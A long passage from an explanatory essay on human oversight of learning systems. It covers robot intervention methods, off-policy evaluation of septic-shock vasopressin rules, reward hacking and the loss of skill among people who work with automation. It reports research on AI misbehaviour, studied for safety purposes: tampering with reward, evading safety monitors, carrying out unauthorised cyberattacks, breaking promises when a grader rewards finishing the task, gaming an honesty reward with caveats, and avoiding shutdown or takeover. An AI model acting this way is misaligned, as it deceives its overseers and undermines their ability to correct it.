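The supervisor states how often the robot may ask for help, and this determines the thresholds. If the limit is 1 per cent and there are 10,000 past situations on record, the risk threshold is the level that 100 of them exceeded. The novelty threshold works the same way. The robot calls the person if either risk or novelty exceeds its threshold. It takes back control only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median, so that control doesn't switch back and forth.

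In a simulated ring-and-peg task, policies trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, in which the person decided when to step in. By the formula from the warehouse test, the interval for this difference starts at about 3 points. Removing either novelty or risk lowered ThriftyDAgger's result to 49. However, the person performed about 44 actions per successful training run with ThriftyDAgger and 20 with HG-DAgger, so the advantage may come partly from having more human data. On a real surgical robot that wound a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to separate the two methods.

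Ten people also supervised three simulated robots at once. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, even though people using HG-DAgger watched the robots full-time. Between calls for help, people using ThriftyDAgger played a card-matching game and found 33 pairs, compared with 21 for the next-best method that called for help. A person can't watch three robots closely, so a system that chooses when to call for help has an advantage here that it wouldn't have with one robot and one attentive supervisor.

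ThriftyDAgger decides when to hand control to the person without estimating which of them is more likely to be right. Under its budget, the robot hands over about the worst 1 per cent of situations, whether the person would do better in 10 per cent of them or in none. Its risk score measures only the robot's chances of success, so the robot may call for help in a position where the person is equally stuck. And because the robot copies what the person does after each call, its skill still depends on the person's.

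Two systems from 2026 hand most of the corrections to software as well. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for stalled progress, which was also what best predicted when people took over in the eight-person study. A critic estimates V, the progress towards success on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate then computes roughly

risk = (1 − V) × (total shortfall in progress over the last few steps).

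If V should rise by 0.02 per step but stays at 0.3 for five steps, the shortfall is 0.1 and the risk is 0.07. The same stall at V = 0.9 gives a risk of only 0.01, because the robot has nearly finished. The full formula gives older steps less weight. When the risk is high enough, the software searches its memory for a similar failure and finds a better position that the robot reached later in that run. A second policy, trained to imitate past recoveries, then steers the arm there.

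On five real tasks, HIL-SERL with UniIntervene succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts and HIL-SERL alone in 81 per cent. With 20 attempts per task, the interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 17 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. The drop in human effort is clearer, with people controlling the robot for 14.6 per cent of training steps instead of 34.3 per cent. But the gate can fire too early or too late if the critic misjudges progress, and the memory may not contain anything useful for a new kind of failure.

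Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, learns the gate during training. At each decision point, a scheduler chooses between the robot's own policy, a controller that steers the robot back towards a successful demonstration, and a hand-structured program for the task. The scheduler learns which choice leads to success, with a small penalty for using the controller or the program. Reliable helpers could still leave the robot's policy with too little practice, so the system regularly runs stretches without help, which lengthen as the policy passes them. On one task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent during training, and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88 per cent.

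Across five tasks with 60 attempts each, UniIntervene++'s final policies succeeded 89.7 per cent of the time, against 83.7 per cent for HIL-SERL. The lower end of the interval for this difference is about 0.6 points, so the improvement meets a margin of zero but not one of two points. People were in control for 0.77 per cent of training steps, compared with 54 per cent for HIL-SERL. But some form of help was still in control for 56 per cent of steps, and much of the operator's work had moved to whoever wrote the task program. Without that program, the policy never succeeded on either of the two tasks where the researchers tested this.

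Measures of human effort also vary a lot between studies. The two systems come from the same laboratory, which tested HIL-SERL on wiping a whiteboard both times. People controlled 31 per cent of steps in the first study and 63 per cent in the second. A person could also take over in both studies, so these experiments support automating routine corrections during training but provide little evidence about removing the supervisor.

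### What old records can show

Trials like the one in the warehouse are slow, and in medicine a bad policy could kill people. *Off-policy evaluation* instead estimates how a new policy would perform from records of what people did. Suppose operators chose option A in 900 cases and option B in 100, and a proposed policy would always choose B. Only the 100 cases are direct evidence about the policy, because the other 900 don't show what would have happened under B.

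Those 100 may also be unusual. Here is an invented breakdown by difficulty:

| | Mild cases (800) | Severe cases (200) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators chose A | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| A succeeded | 624 (80%) | 36 (30%) | 660 (73%) |
| Operators chose B | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| B succeeded | 18 (90%) | 40 (50%) | 58 (58%) |

B looks much worse overall, although it did better in both groups, because operators kept it mostly for severe cases. *Importance weighting* corrects for this by counting each record in proportion to how much more often the new policy would make that choice:

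estimated value = (1/n) × Σ [π_new(aᵢ | sᵢ) ÷ π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ)] × rᵢ.

Here n is the number of records, sᵢ is the situation in record i, aᵢ is the operator's action and rᵢ is the result. The new policy would take that action with probability π_new, and the operators took it with probability π_old. A policy that always chooses B gives every record of A a weight of zero. Operators chose B in 2.5 per cent of mild cases and 40 per cent of severe ones, so each record of B gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.025 = 40 if the case was mild and 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 if it was severe. The estimate is (18 × 40 + 40 × 2.5) ÷ 1,000, or 82 per cent. B would achieve the same rate on all 1,000 cases if its success rate in each group held, whereas the operators achieved 72 per cent.

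However, 72 of those 82 points come from 18 mild cases, and one more failure among them would lower the estimate by 4 points. By a standard formula, the weighted records carry about as much information as 31 equally weighted ones. If operators had never chosen B in mild cases, the formula would not account for those cases.

The method fails when operators respond to something that the records leave out. Suppose nobody recorded which cases were severe. The analyst sees only that operators chose B 10 per cent of the time, gives each of those records a weight of 10, and gets an estimate of 58 per cent. The proposed policy looks 14 points worse than the operators, though it is 10 points better. If operators had saved B for the easy cases, the estimate would have been too high and made a poor policy look good. Statisticians call this problem *hidden confounding*. Collecting more records of the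 same kind reduces the random error in the estimate but doesn't remove the bias.

Long tasks make the shortage of matching records much worse, because the weights for successive steps multiply. If a new policy and a doctor agree on 90 per cent of hourly decisions, and agreement in each hour is independent of the others, they agree for a full day on only 8 per cent of patients and for five days on about three in a million.

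### The case of septic shock

Intensive care has been the main test of these methods. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the "AI Clinician", which learned from hospital records how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to its recommendations. Critics replied that few patients' treatment had matched those recommendations throughout, so the system's estimated benefit depended on a small number of records. They also noted that sicker patients get more drugs, for reasons that the records only partly capture. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) say that work in this field has often risked overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations because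 the field lacked a standard procedure.

The most prominent recent attempt concerns *septic shock*, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first give norepinephrine to raise blood pressure and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but they disagree about when to add it. The guidelines suggest doing so at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (2026) notes that this range comes from expert practice and not from randomised trials, so the standard a system must beat is itself uncertain.

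In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a rule on the records of 3,608 patients in California to decide every hour, for up to five days, whether to start vasopressin. The rule's reward combines survival with short-term measures such as blood pressure and organ function. They tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

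The rule would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of those patients, typically at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20, while doctors started it in 31 per cent, typically at 0.37. The researchers used a form of importance weighting to estimate reward, and the estimate was higher for the rule than for the doctors. In a separate analysis, the odds of dying were 19 per cent lower when the doctors' decisions matched the rule.

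The records contain little direct evidence about the rule's timing. Among 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the doctors chose vasopressin at some point, they chose the same hour in only 14 per cent of cases. The result also depended on design choices. When Kalimouttou and colleagues lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95, so that the rule counted distant rewards a little less, the reduction in the odds of dying shrank to 9 per cent, and the interval included no effect. The result was also not statistically significant when they used two-hour blocks or gave every part of the reward the same weight.

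The researchers calculated an *E-value* of 1.46, meaning that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole benefit if it made both matching the rule and surviving about 1.46 times as likely. Those associations aren't very strong. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that some teams were more vigilant. Such a team might start vasopressin promptly and also find the source of the infection sooner, and the records didn't include when doctors dealt with the source. Two checks for obviously false effects, such as an influence on whether patients died in odd or even hours, found none, which is mildly reassuring.

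Doctors had other reasons for caution. *ABC’S of AI* (2026), a guide to help clinicians read such studies, considers the OVISS benefit larger than expected, because earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs together put the risk of death at 0.95 times that of other treatment, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, told CHEST Physician, in *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

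Other hospital records suggest the opposite. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25. Among the 57 patients whose doctors departed from the protocol, 47 per cent of those who got vasopressin too early developed an irregular heartbeat, against 13 per cent of those who should have had it but didn't. The group is small, and patients who get a drug early may differ from patients who don't get it at all. This second weakness makes the study unconvincing, and it also affects the much larger OVISS.

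A randomised trial published in October 2026 directly tested starting vasopressin earlier. According to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan*, each hospital followed one of two strategies at a time, adding vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of either 0.1 (early) or 0.4 (late). Doctors could depart from the strategy when they thought a patient needed something else. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports that, among 3,959 patients, 31.8 per cent had died after 28 days under the early strategy and 33.0 per cent under the late one. The researchers concluded that starting earlier did not reduce deaths. If each strategy covered about half the patients, the results are compatible with anything from about 4 percentage points fewer deaths under the early strategy to 2 points more.

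The trial undermines the simplest lesson from OVISS, that hospitals could save many lives just by starting vasopressin sooner. It doesn't refute the OVISS rule, which also considers the time since shock began, organ failure and lactate, a chemical in the blood that rises in shock. In the OVISS records, three simple rules for starting the drug did worse than the doctors. The doctors' freedom in the trial also reduced the difference in treatment between the two groups. Among the patients whose treatment was most likely to differ, 68 per cent received vasopressin under the early strategy and 43 per cent under the late one, so many would have had the same treatment either way.

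Newer studies still rely mostly on old records. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained a policy for steroid doses on one American database and checked it on another. Kalimouttou and colleagues say their rule needs randomised trials before doctors use it.

Such a trial could begin with doctors treating patients as usual while the hospital records where the rule would have chosen differently. Doctors could then reject recommendations that are plainly unsafe. For the remaining disagreements, where doctors consider both options acceptable, the hospital could choose between the rule and the doctor at random. If the two disagreed about 300 of 1,000 patients, the trial would compare results for those 300 only, so patients who would get the same treatment anyway wouldn't dilute the difference.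 The results would also show which kinds of patient do better under the rule, and the hospital could let the rule decide for only those patients.

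## What goes wrong when a system optimises a score?

The vasopressin rule's reward included blood pressure. A drug can raise blood pressure without saving the patient, and a system that searches for the highest score will choose such treatments along with the ones that work. A system that copies doctors is less prone to this, because it gives each treatment about as often as they did.

When a system optimises a score instead of copying an operator, the operator's skill no longer limits it, but it can exploit any error in the score. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure.

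### The other five per cent

Suppose a success detector like HIL-SERL's checks whether a robot has inserted a memory card, and is right 95 per cent of the time for both successes and failures. The robot succeeds in 60 per cent of its attempts, so the detector counts 59 per cent as successes (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05). Once in a thousand attempts, the robot ends up holding the card just in front of the slot, which always looks like a completed insertion from the camera's angle.

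Training makes rewarded behaviour more common. In a simple model, each round of training multiplies each behaviour's share by its score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the trick | Success by the detector's count | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 59% | 60% |
| 7 | 4% | 61% | 58% |
| 14 | 62% | 84% | 23% |
| 21 | 98% | 99% | 1% |

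Hardly anything changes in the first seven rounds. After that, an engineer who looks only at the detector's count would think the robot was improving quickly.

A real robot would also get better at inserting cards, so the trick of holding the card in front of the slot would spread more slowly, but it would still spread. The trick scores 100 per cent, while a robot that always inserted the card would score only 95 per cent, because the detector misses one real success in twenty. A clone of the operator would use the trick about as often as the operator did.

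The 95 per cent is an average over examples the engineers collected, so it gives no information about positions that only a searching robot reaches. The engineers can label pictures of the trick as failures and retrain the detector, but the robot then searches against the new detector, and they may have to label and retrain again.

### Passing the check without doing the work

For language models, the success measure is often an automatic check, such as software tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes AI agents that write the expected answers into a program or attack the tests.

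In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments (tasks paired with automatic graders) that they knew were hackable. In higher-stakes simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. Anthropic's production models did none of this in the same tests, according to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026). The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, or of the model seeking reward beyond its current task.

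*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports that the model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, and refused when someone urged it to "go rogue". It misbehaved when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was visible. This is fairly reassuring about chat but less so about agents, whose everyday work often resembles a graded task. The experiment also used only environments chosen for their flaws, so it shows what heavy exposure to them can do and not what normal training does.

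Normal training has flawed environments too. Xataka reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun writing comments to a reviewer in tasks that had no reviewer, and it was exploiting a reward for honesty by piling up warnings and caveats. Presumably caveats tended to accompany honesty in the examples behind the reward, much as a card near the slot usually means a card in the slot. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Some human reviewers had dismissed real alarms as false.

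Finished models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, a security start-up, tested them on 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* lists 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Twenty-five scenarios is a small sample, but a gap that wide suggests that developers' choices matter a good deal.

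Hacking doesn't always appear, either. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that EleutherAI, a research group, deliberately trained models against a faulty checker but could not produce high rates of hacking in any run within its budget. The gap between the faulty checker's scores and a sound one's grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts that contained bugs the faulty tests missed. This is evidence against alarm, but a short run could end before hacking spreads. In the memory card example, too, the trick stays rare for many rounds before it spreads.

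### Convincing the rater

In 2017, OpenAI researchers used the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The raters saw the scene from a single camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. Training made hovering more common because the raters approved of it, although nothing in the robot represented the raters or their eyesight. The researchers had to add lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

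*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured the same effect in text. The researchers used human approval to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether each result was correct. After training, people approved more of the results, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points, and the share of faulty programs they accepted rose by 18 points.

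The researchers then replaced the flawed reward with a perfect one, which a model earned only by giving the right answer or passing every test. Correctness went up, while human approval rose slightly or even fell. When the models answered questions, their explanations were so unconvincing that people often chose "unsure". So the misleading answers came mainly from the error in the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The approval results are a problem for anyone who hopes to train a system to surpass its supervisors using approval alone, because approval did not reliably rise with correctness.

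Commercial products now learn from their users' approval. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete on whether programmers accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion that users accept with probability p is then worth

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the system does best by staying silent when p is below 25 per cent.

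The company's larger assistant, Composer, edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that its reward comes from how users respond, and that a new version can go out every five hours. When they compared versions on live users, they found modest gains, with edits 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code and dissatisfied replies falling by 3.13 per cent.

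Composer also learned two exploits during training. The engineers had been throwing away examples in which it issued an invalid command. If success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a task has a 20 per cent chance of success, attempting it scores −0.6 on average. An invalid command scored 0, so Composer issued invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The number of edits would have fallen steeply, but the engineers noticed the decline and changed the reward.

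Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in front of real users than in a simulation, so each one works like a bug report. That seems right for exploits that annoy people or change a number somebody is tracking. But if an answer is wrong and convincing, users would keep the edit without complaining, and both of the company's measures would improve.

### Not getting stopped

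Composer avoided bad feedback by asking needless questions, which gave users nothing to object to. A machine that learns from takeovers could similarly learn to avoid them, and Orseau and Armstrong (2016) show in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that this can happen even when nobody penalises the takeover.

A hypothetical warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for fetching boxes from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone carries the robot back in before it gets any reward. If the robot averages these outcomes, going out is worth 0.5, so it learns to stay indoors, even though its owner values fetching more. In another setting, the same averaging could lead a robot to disable its stop button.

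Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions teach it neither to avoid them nor to seek them. They prove that some common algorithms already have this property. One of them, Q-learning, moves its estimate for an action towards

reward + γ × (value of the *best* action available next).

The best action outdoors is to continue fetching, which is worth 1, so going out keeps its full value however often somebody interrupts the trip. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action that actually came next, including being carried indoors, so its estimate of the value of going out falls to about 0.5. A small change to Sarsa fixes this. The proofs assume that the interruptions leave the learner enough chances to try everything.

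HIL-SERL's critic also bases its estimates on the robot's own next action, not the operator's, so it should have some of this protection. RLIF deliberately gives up this protection by penalising takeovers. Driving well is usually how a car avoids a takeover, but there are other ways. Under HACO's constant penalty, the car never moved. A car could also learn manoeuvres that alarm drivers less than they should, such as closing on the vehicle ahead too gradually for anyone to notice.

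Optimising a score can also go wrong when the driver isn't watching. Suppose a car gains 0.3 in time by squeezing through a narrow gap, and an attentive driver takes over in 80 per cent of cases, for a penalty of 1 each time. On average the penalty outweighs the gain, but if the driver isn't watching and doesn't take over, the car gains 0.3 with no penalty.

| What the car can detect | Value of squeezing through | What it learns |
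|---|---|---|
| The driver is watching | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | Wait |
| The driver is looking at a phone | 0.3 | Squeeze through |
| Nothing about the driver, who watches 70% of the time | 0.3 − 0.56 = −0.26 | Always wait |

This can happen without any intention to deceive, as long as the car has an input that reveals the driver's attention, such as a cabin camera or the pressure of hands on the wheel. Removing that input would help, and so would reviewing a random sample of unwatched driving and applying the penalty afterwards. RLIF's simulated operators judged every step, so its tests couldn't have exposed the problem.

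### Seeking the reward itself

Language models provide the best experimental evidence on behaviour that depends on who is judging. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguish reward hacking from *reward seeking*. A model that always skips difficult software tests is reward hacking, perhaps out of a narrow habit. A reward-seeking model has some representation of its grader, and its behaviour depends on what it has learned the grader rewards. It may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, so ordinary testing can't distinguish it from a model that does what its developers intend.

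To test whether a model follows its grader, the researchers changed what it had learned about the grader. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one habit and the company's leadership wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the copies' behaviour then differs in the direction the grader rewards, the model is following the grader. Many of the tests used harmless habits, such as which kind of quotation mark to use in a program.

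The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run without safety training. In the most serious test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. Each figure below comes from about 300 trials.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
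|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model kept its promises nearly every time when, according to the documents, honesty was rewarded. Anyone who tested it only under that condition would have concluded that it was honest.

The researchers checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. On short programming tasks, models trained to please users, the grader or the company's leadership each showed the largest gap for the party they were trained to please. A model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat showed a gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original model. The method has weaknesses. The invented documents can shift behaviour in other ways, for example simply by bringing up honesty, and the findings cover only the situations tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project,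 reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The two training runs may have differed a great deal, so both results can be true, but the rise in o3 is evidence about one run and does not yet establish a general rule.

Why would training favour such a thing? A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, gives part of the answer. In its simplest form,

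change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward.

Suppose half of a model's answers contain many caveats and earn 0.7 on average, while the other half contain few and earn 0.5. The change in the share of answers with many caveats is the covariance between caveats and reward, 0.05, divided by the average reward, 0.6. The share therefore rises by about 8 points in one round, to 58 per cent. This can happen even if nobody rewards caveats, as long as they occur alongside whatever earns the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive this equation for reinforcement learning on language models in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, and report that its estimates closely tracked how traits changed in models they trained.

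Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a similar framework. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. As a toy example, suppose each round of training doubles the odds of any approach that earns reward. A trick that works in only one environment starts at odds of 1 in 100, and a general habit of working out what the grader wants starts at 1 in a million. After 20 rounds in that one environment, both have doubled 20 times, so the trick's odds are still 10,000 times the habit's. If the 20 rounds are spread over 20 environments, each with its own trick, each trick's odds double only once, to 2 in 100, while the habit's odds double 20 times, to about even. *Physics of RL*, which studies a toy model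 of this kind, found that enough variety could make up for even a very small starting probability.

This is uncomfortable because varied training is the usual way to prevent narrow tricks. OpenAI researchers have tried another way, adding a small share of realistic conversations to normal training and rewarding the model for truthfulness, fairness and accepting correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, which covered areas such as deception and reward hacking, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. The result is encouraging, but a reward-seeking model would also do well on a test if it recognised that it was being tested.

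### What the safeguards cost

The commonest safeguard is the penalty from the summarization study, which charges a model for moving away from a clone of human behaviour. For a single choice, the best policy under this penalty uses each behaviour in proportion to

(the clone's share) × exp(score ÷ β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. In the memory card example, the clone uses the trick once in a thousand attempts, and the trick scores 1 while an ordinary attempt scores 0.59.

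| Strength of the penalty, β | Attempts that use the trick |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% |

A strong enough penalty keeps the trick rare, but it would also keep an equally rare good method from spreading. If the operator had an excellent way of inserting the card that appeared once in a thousand attempts and that the detector always recognised, the penalty would treat it exactly like the trick, because the penalty depends on how unusual a behaviour is and how well it scores. Engineers can only try several penalty strengths, inspect the real results and stop where these begin to get worse.

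The text in which models reason before they answer helps supervisors catch cheating. MIRI cites a finding that 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale. But when models train on checkable results, their reasoning can drift into strange, almost unreadable language. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, allows unlimited drift, and that developers can't limit the drift without also limiting the reward a model can expect. The proof doesn't show that this loss of reward is large. In the experiments, drift arose on new kinds of reasoning task, where the original model could not already produce the behaviour. Those are the tasks on which a system has the most to gain from going beyond imitation.

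*Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the search in another way. The system ranks the actions a person might take by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks among those at random, in proportion to how often the person would take each. Moving left is the better choice for the driver behind the stopped lorry, but the driver does it only two times in ten. With q at 20 per cent, the car always moves left, so it does better than the operator while taking only actions the operator sometimes takes.

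No behaviour can become more than 1/q times as common as it was with the person. At q = 1 per cent, the memory card trick can rise from 0.1 per cent of attempts to at most 10 per cent. The guarantee weakens over a long task if the system chooses this way at every step. At q = 20 per cent, a given sequence of ten steps can become 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, times as likely. Ranking whole runs avoids this but needs far more data. The system also never does anything that no person would do, which rules out the most interesting improvements. The fence in ReF-HIL has the same drawback.

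*MONA* (2025) keeps the search and shortens its reach. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a later reward raises the value of every step that led to it, including the steps that set up a cheat. MONA trains each step only on

immediate reward + an overseer's approval,

where the approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Take a robot that earns 1 for every box it pushes into a hole until a camera sees a box there and ends the job. Its owner wants one box delivered. Ordinary training can teach it to park a box in front of the camera first, because that step leads to several more rewards. Under MONA, the parking earns nothing at once, and an overseer who sees no use in it gives no approval, so the robot has no reason to learn it. The overseer doesn't have to understand the cheat, only to withhold approval from a step that seems pointless.

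The system can still cheat within a single step, for example by taking an action that immediately fools the overseer. MONA's researchers consider this easier to deal with, and they present the method as exchanging multi-step hacking for single-step hacking. TAMER made a similar exchange without aiming at safety. The drawback is that the system plans no further ahead than its overseer can. If the overseer sees no point in changing lanes 200 metres behind a lorry, the system would get no approval for it, and the time saved later would not count. A Go program trained this way would learn only the sacrifices whose purpose its overseer could already see.

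## What happens to human oversight once the system is better?

An operator who doesn't understand why a move is good may take over and stop it. As the system improves, a larger share of the actions that surprise the operator are good ones, so a larger share of the takeovers are mistakes.

### When mistakes become rare

Suppose an operator stops nine out of ten of a car's mistakes and needlessly takes over on 2 per cent of its good actions. Over 10,000 decisions, the results are:

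| | Early in training | Much later |
|---|---|---|
| The car's mistakes | 1,000 | 10 |
| Mistakes the operator stops | 900 | 9 |
| Good actions the operator overrules | 180 | 200 |
| Share of takeovers that were justified | 83% | 4% |

The operator is equally good at the job in both columns. In practice, someone watching such a reliable car would probably relax. If they took over needlessly only 20 times and stopped 5 of the 10 mistakes, 20 per cent of the takeovers would be justified, but half the mistakes would get through.

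Most of the training methods in earlier sections would learn the wrong things from the second column. RLIF would penalize about 200 good actions and 9 bad ones. HG-DAgger would copy the needless corrections, and RECAP would label them all as good. Expert intervention learning would label any mistake that the operator missed as good enough. HIL-SERL would be less affected because it evaluates corrections by their results, but it would learn little from results about mistakes that happen once in a thousand decisions.

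Engineers could give takeovers less weight as the system improves, as OHP-RL does when its critic rates the robot's action above the person's. But if the critic wrongly rates one of the ten remaining mistakes above the person's correction, the system will discount the correction that could have fixed it.

### Skill without practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Automation usually leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, the hardest part of the job, while taking over the routine work that used to keep the operator in practice.

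The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without such software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026).

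Something besides the doctors' skill may have changed. If they saved the software for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, there would have been fewer adenomas to find in the unaided procedures. Sánchez also mentions the season and the short observation periods, and treats the result as an early signal.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

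| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent, which would be nearly as large in relative terms as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and the patients' reasons for having a colonoscopy changed over time.

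Both studies could be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software when researchers tested their unaided skill, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. A safety driver is more like the Polish doctors, because the car does most of the driving and the driver has to be ready to take over at any moment.

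### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Even a skilled operator has to judge when the system is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers graded about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 82 and 46 per cent for the most experienced. Real systems make far fewer errors than this one, and no patient depended on the answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to clinics.

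A missing alarm can mislead people too. In a small test, ten British breast-screening readers looked for cancers that the software had missed. Their median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent when they worked with the software. The test included an unusually high share of software errors, but the same thing could happen with robots that call for help, because an operator who expects a call may assume that all is well when none comes.

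Training people about AI may not be enough to prevent this. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received wrong suggestions in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped a little.

People also reject good advice. In a trial with 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, had a median score of 76 per cent on difficult written cases, and those without it scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 92. The trial didn't measure why doctors with access to GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone, but the researchers suggest that some dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found something similar when people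 checked facts in AI-written sentences. Even when the AI's verdict was right and people saw it with its evidence and reasoning, they gave the wrong answer 14 per cent of the time.

Sánchez suggests that the difference lies in how hard the system's output is to check. A doctor can look at a marked spot on a screen in a moment, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This idea is untested, but it would also apply to takeovers. An operator can see at once that a robot has dropped a part, but it is harder to judge a car's lane change 200 metres behind a lorry without repeating the car's calculations.

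### Whose decision should stand?

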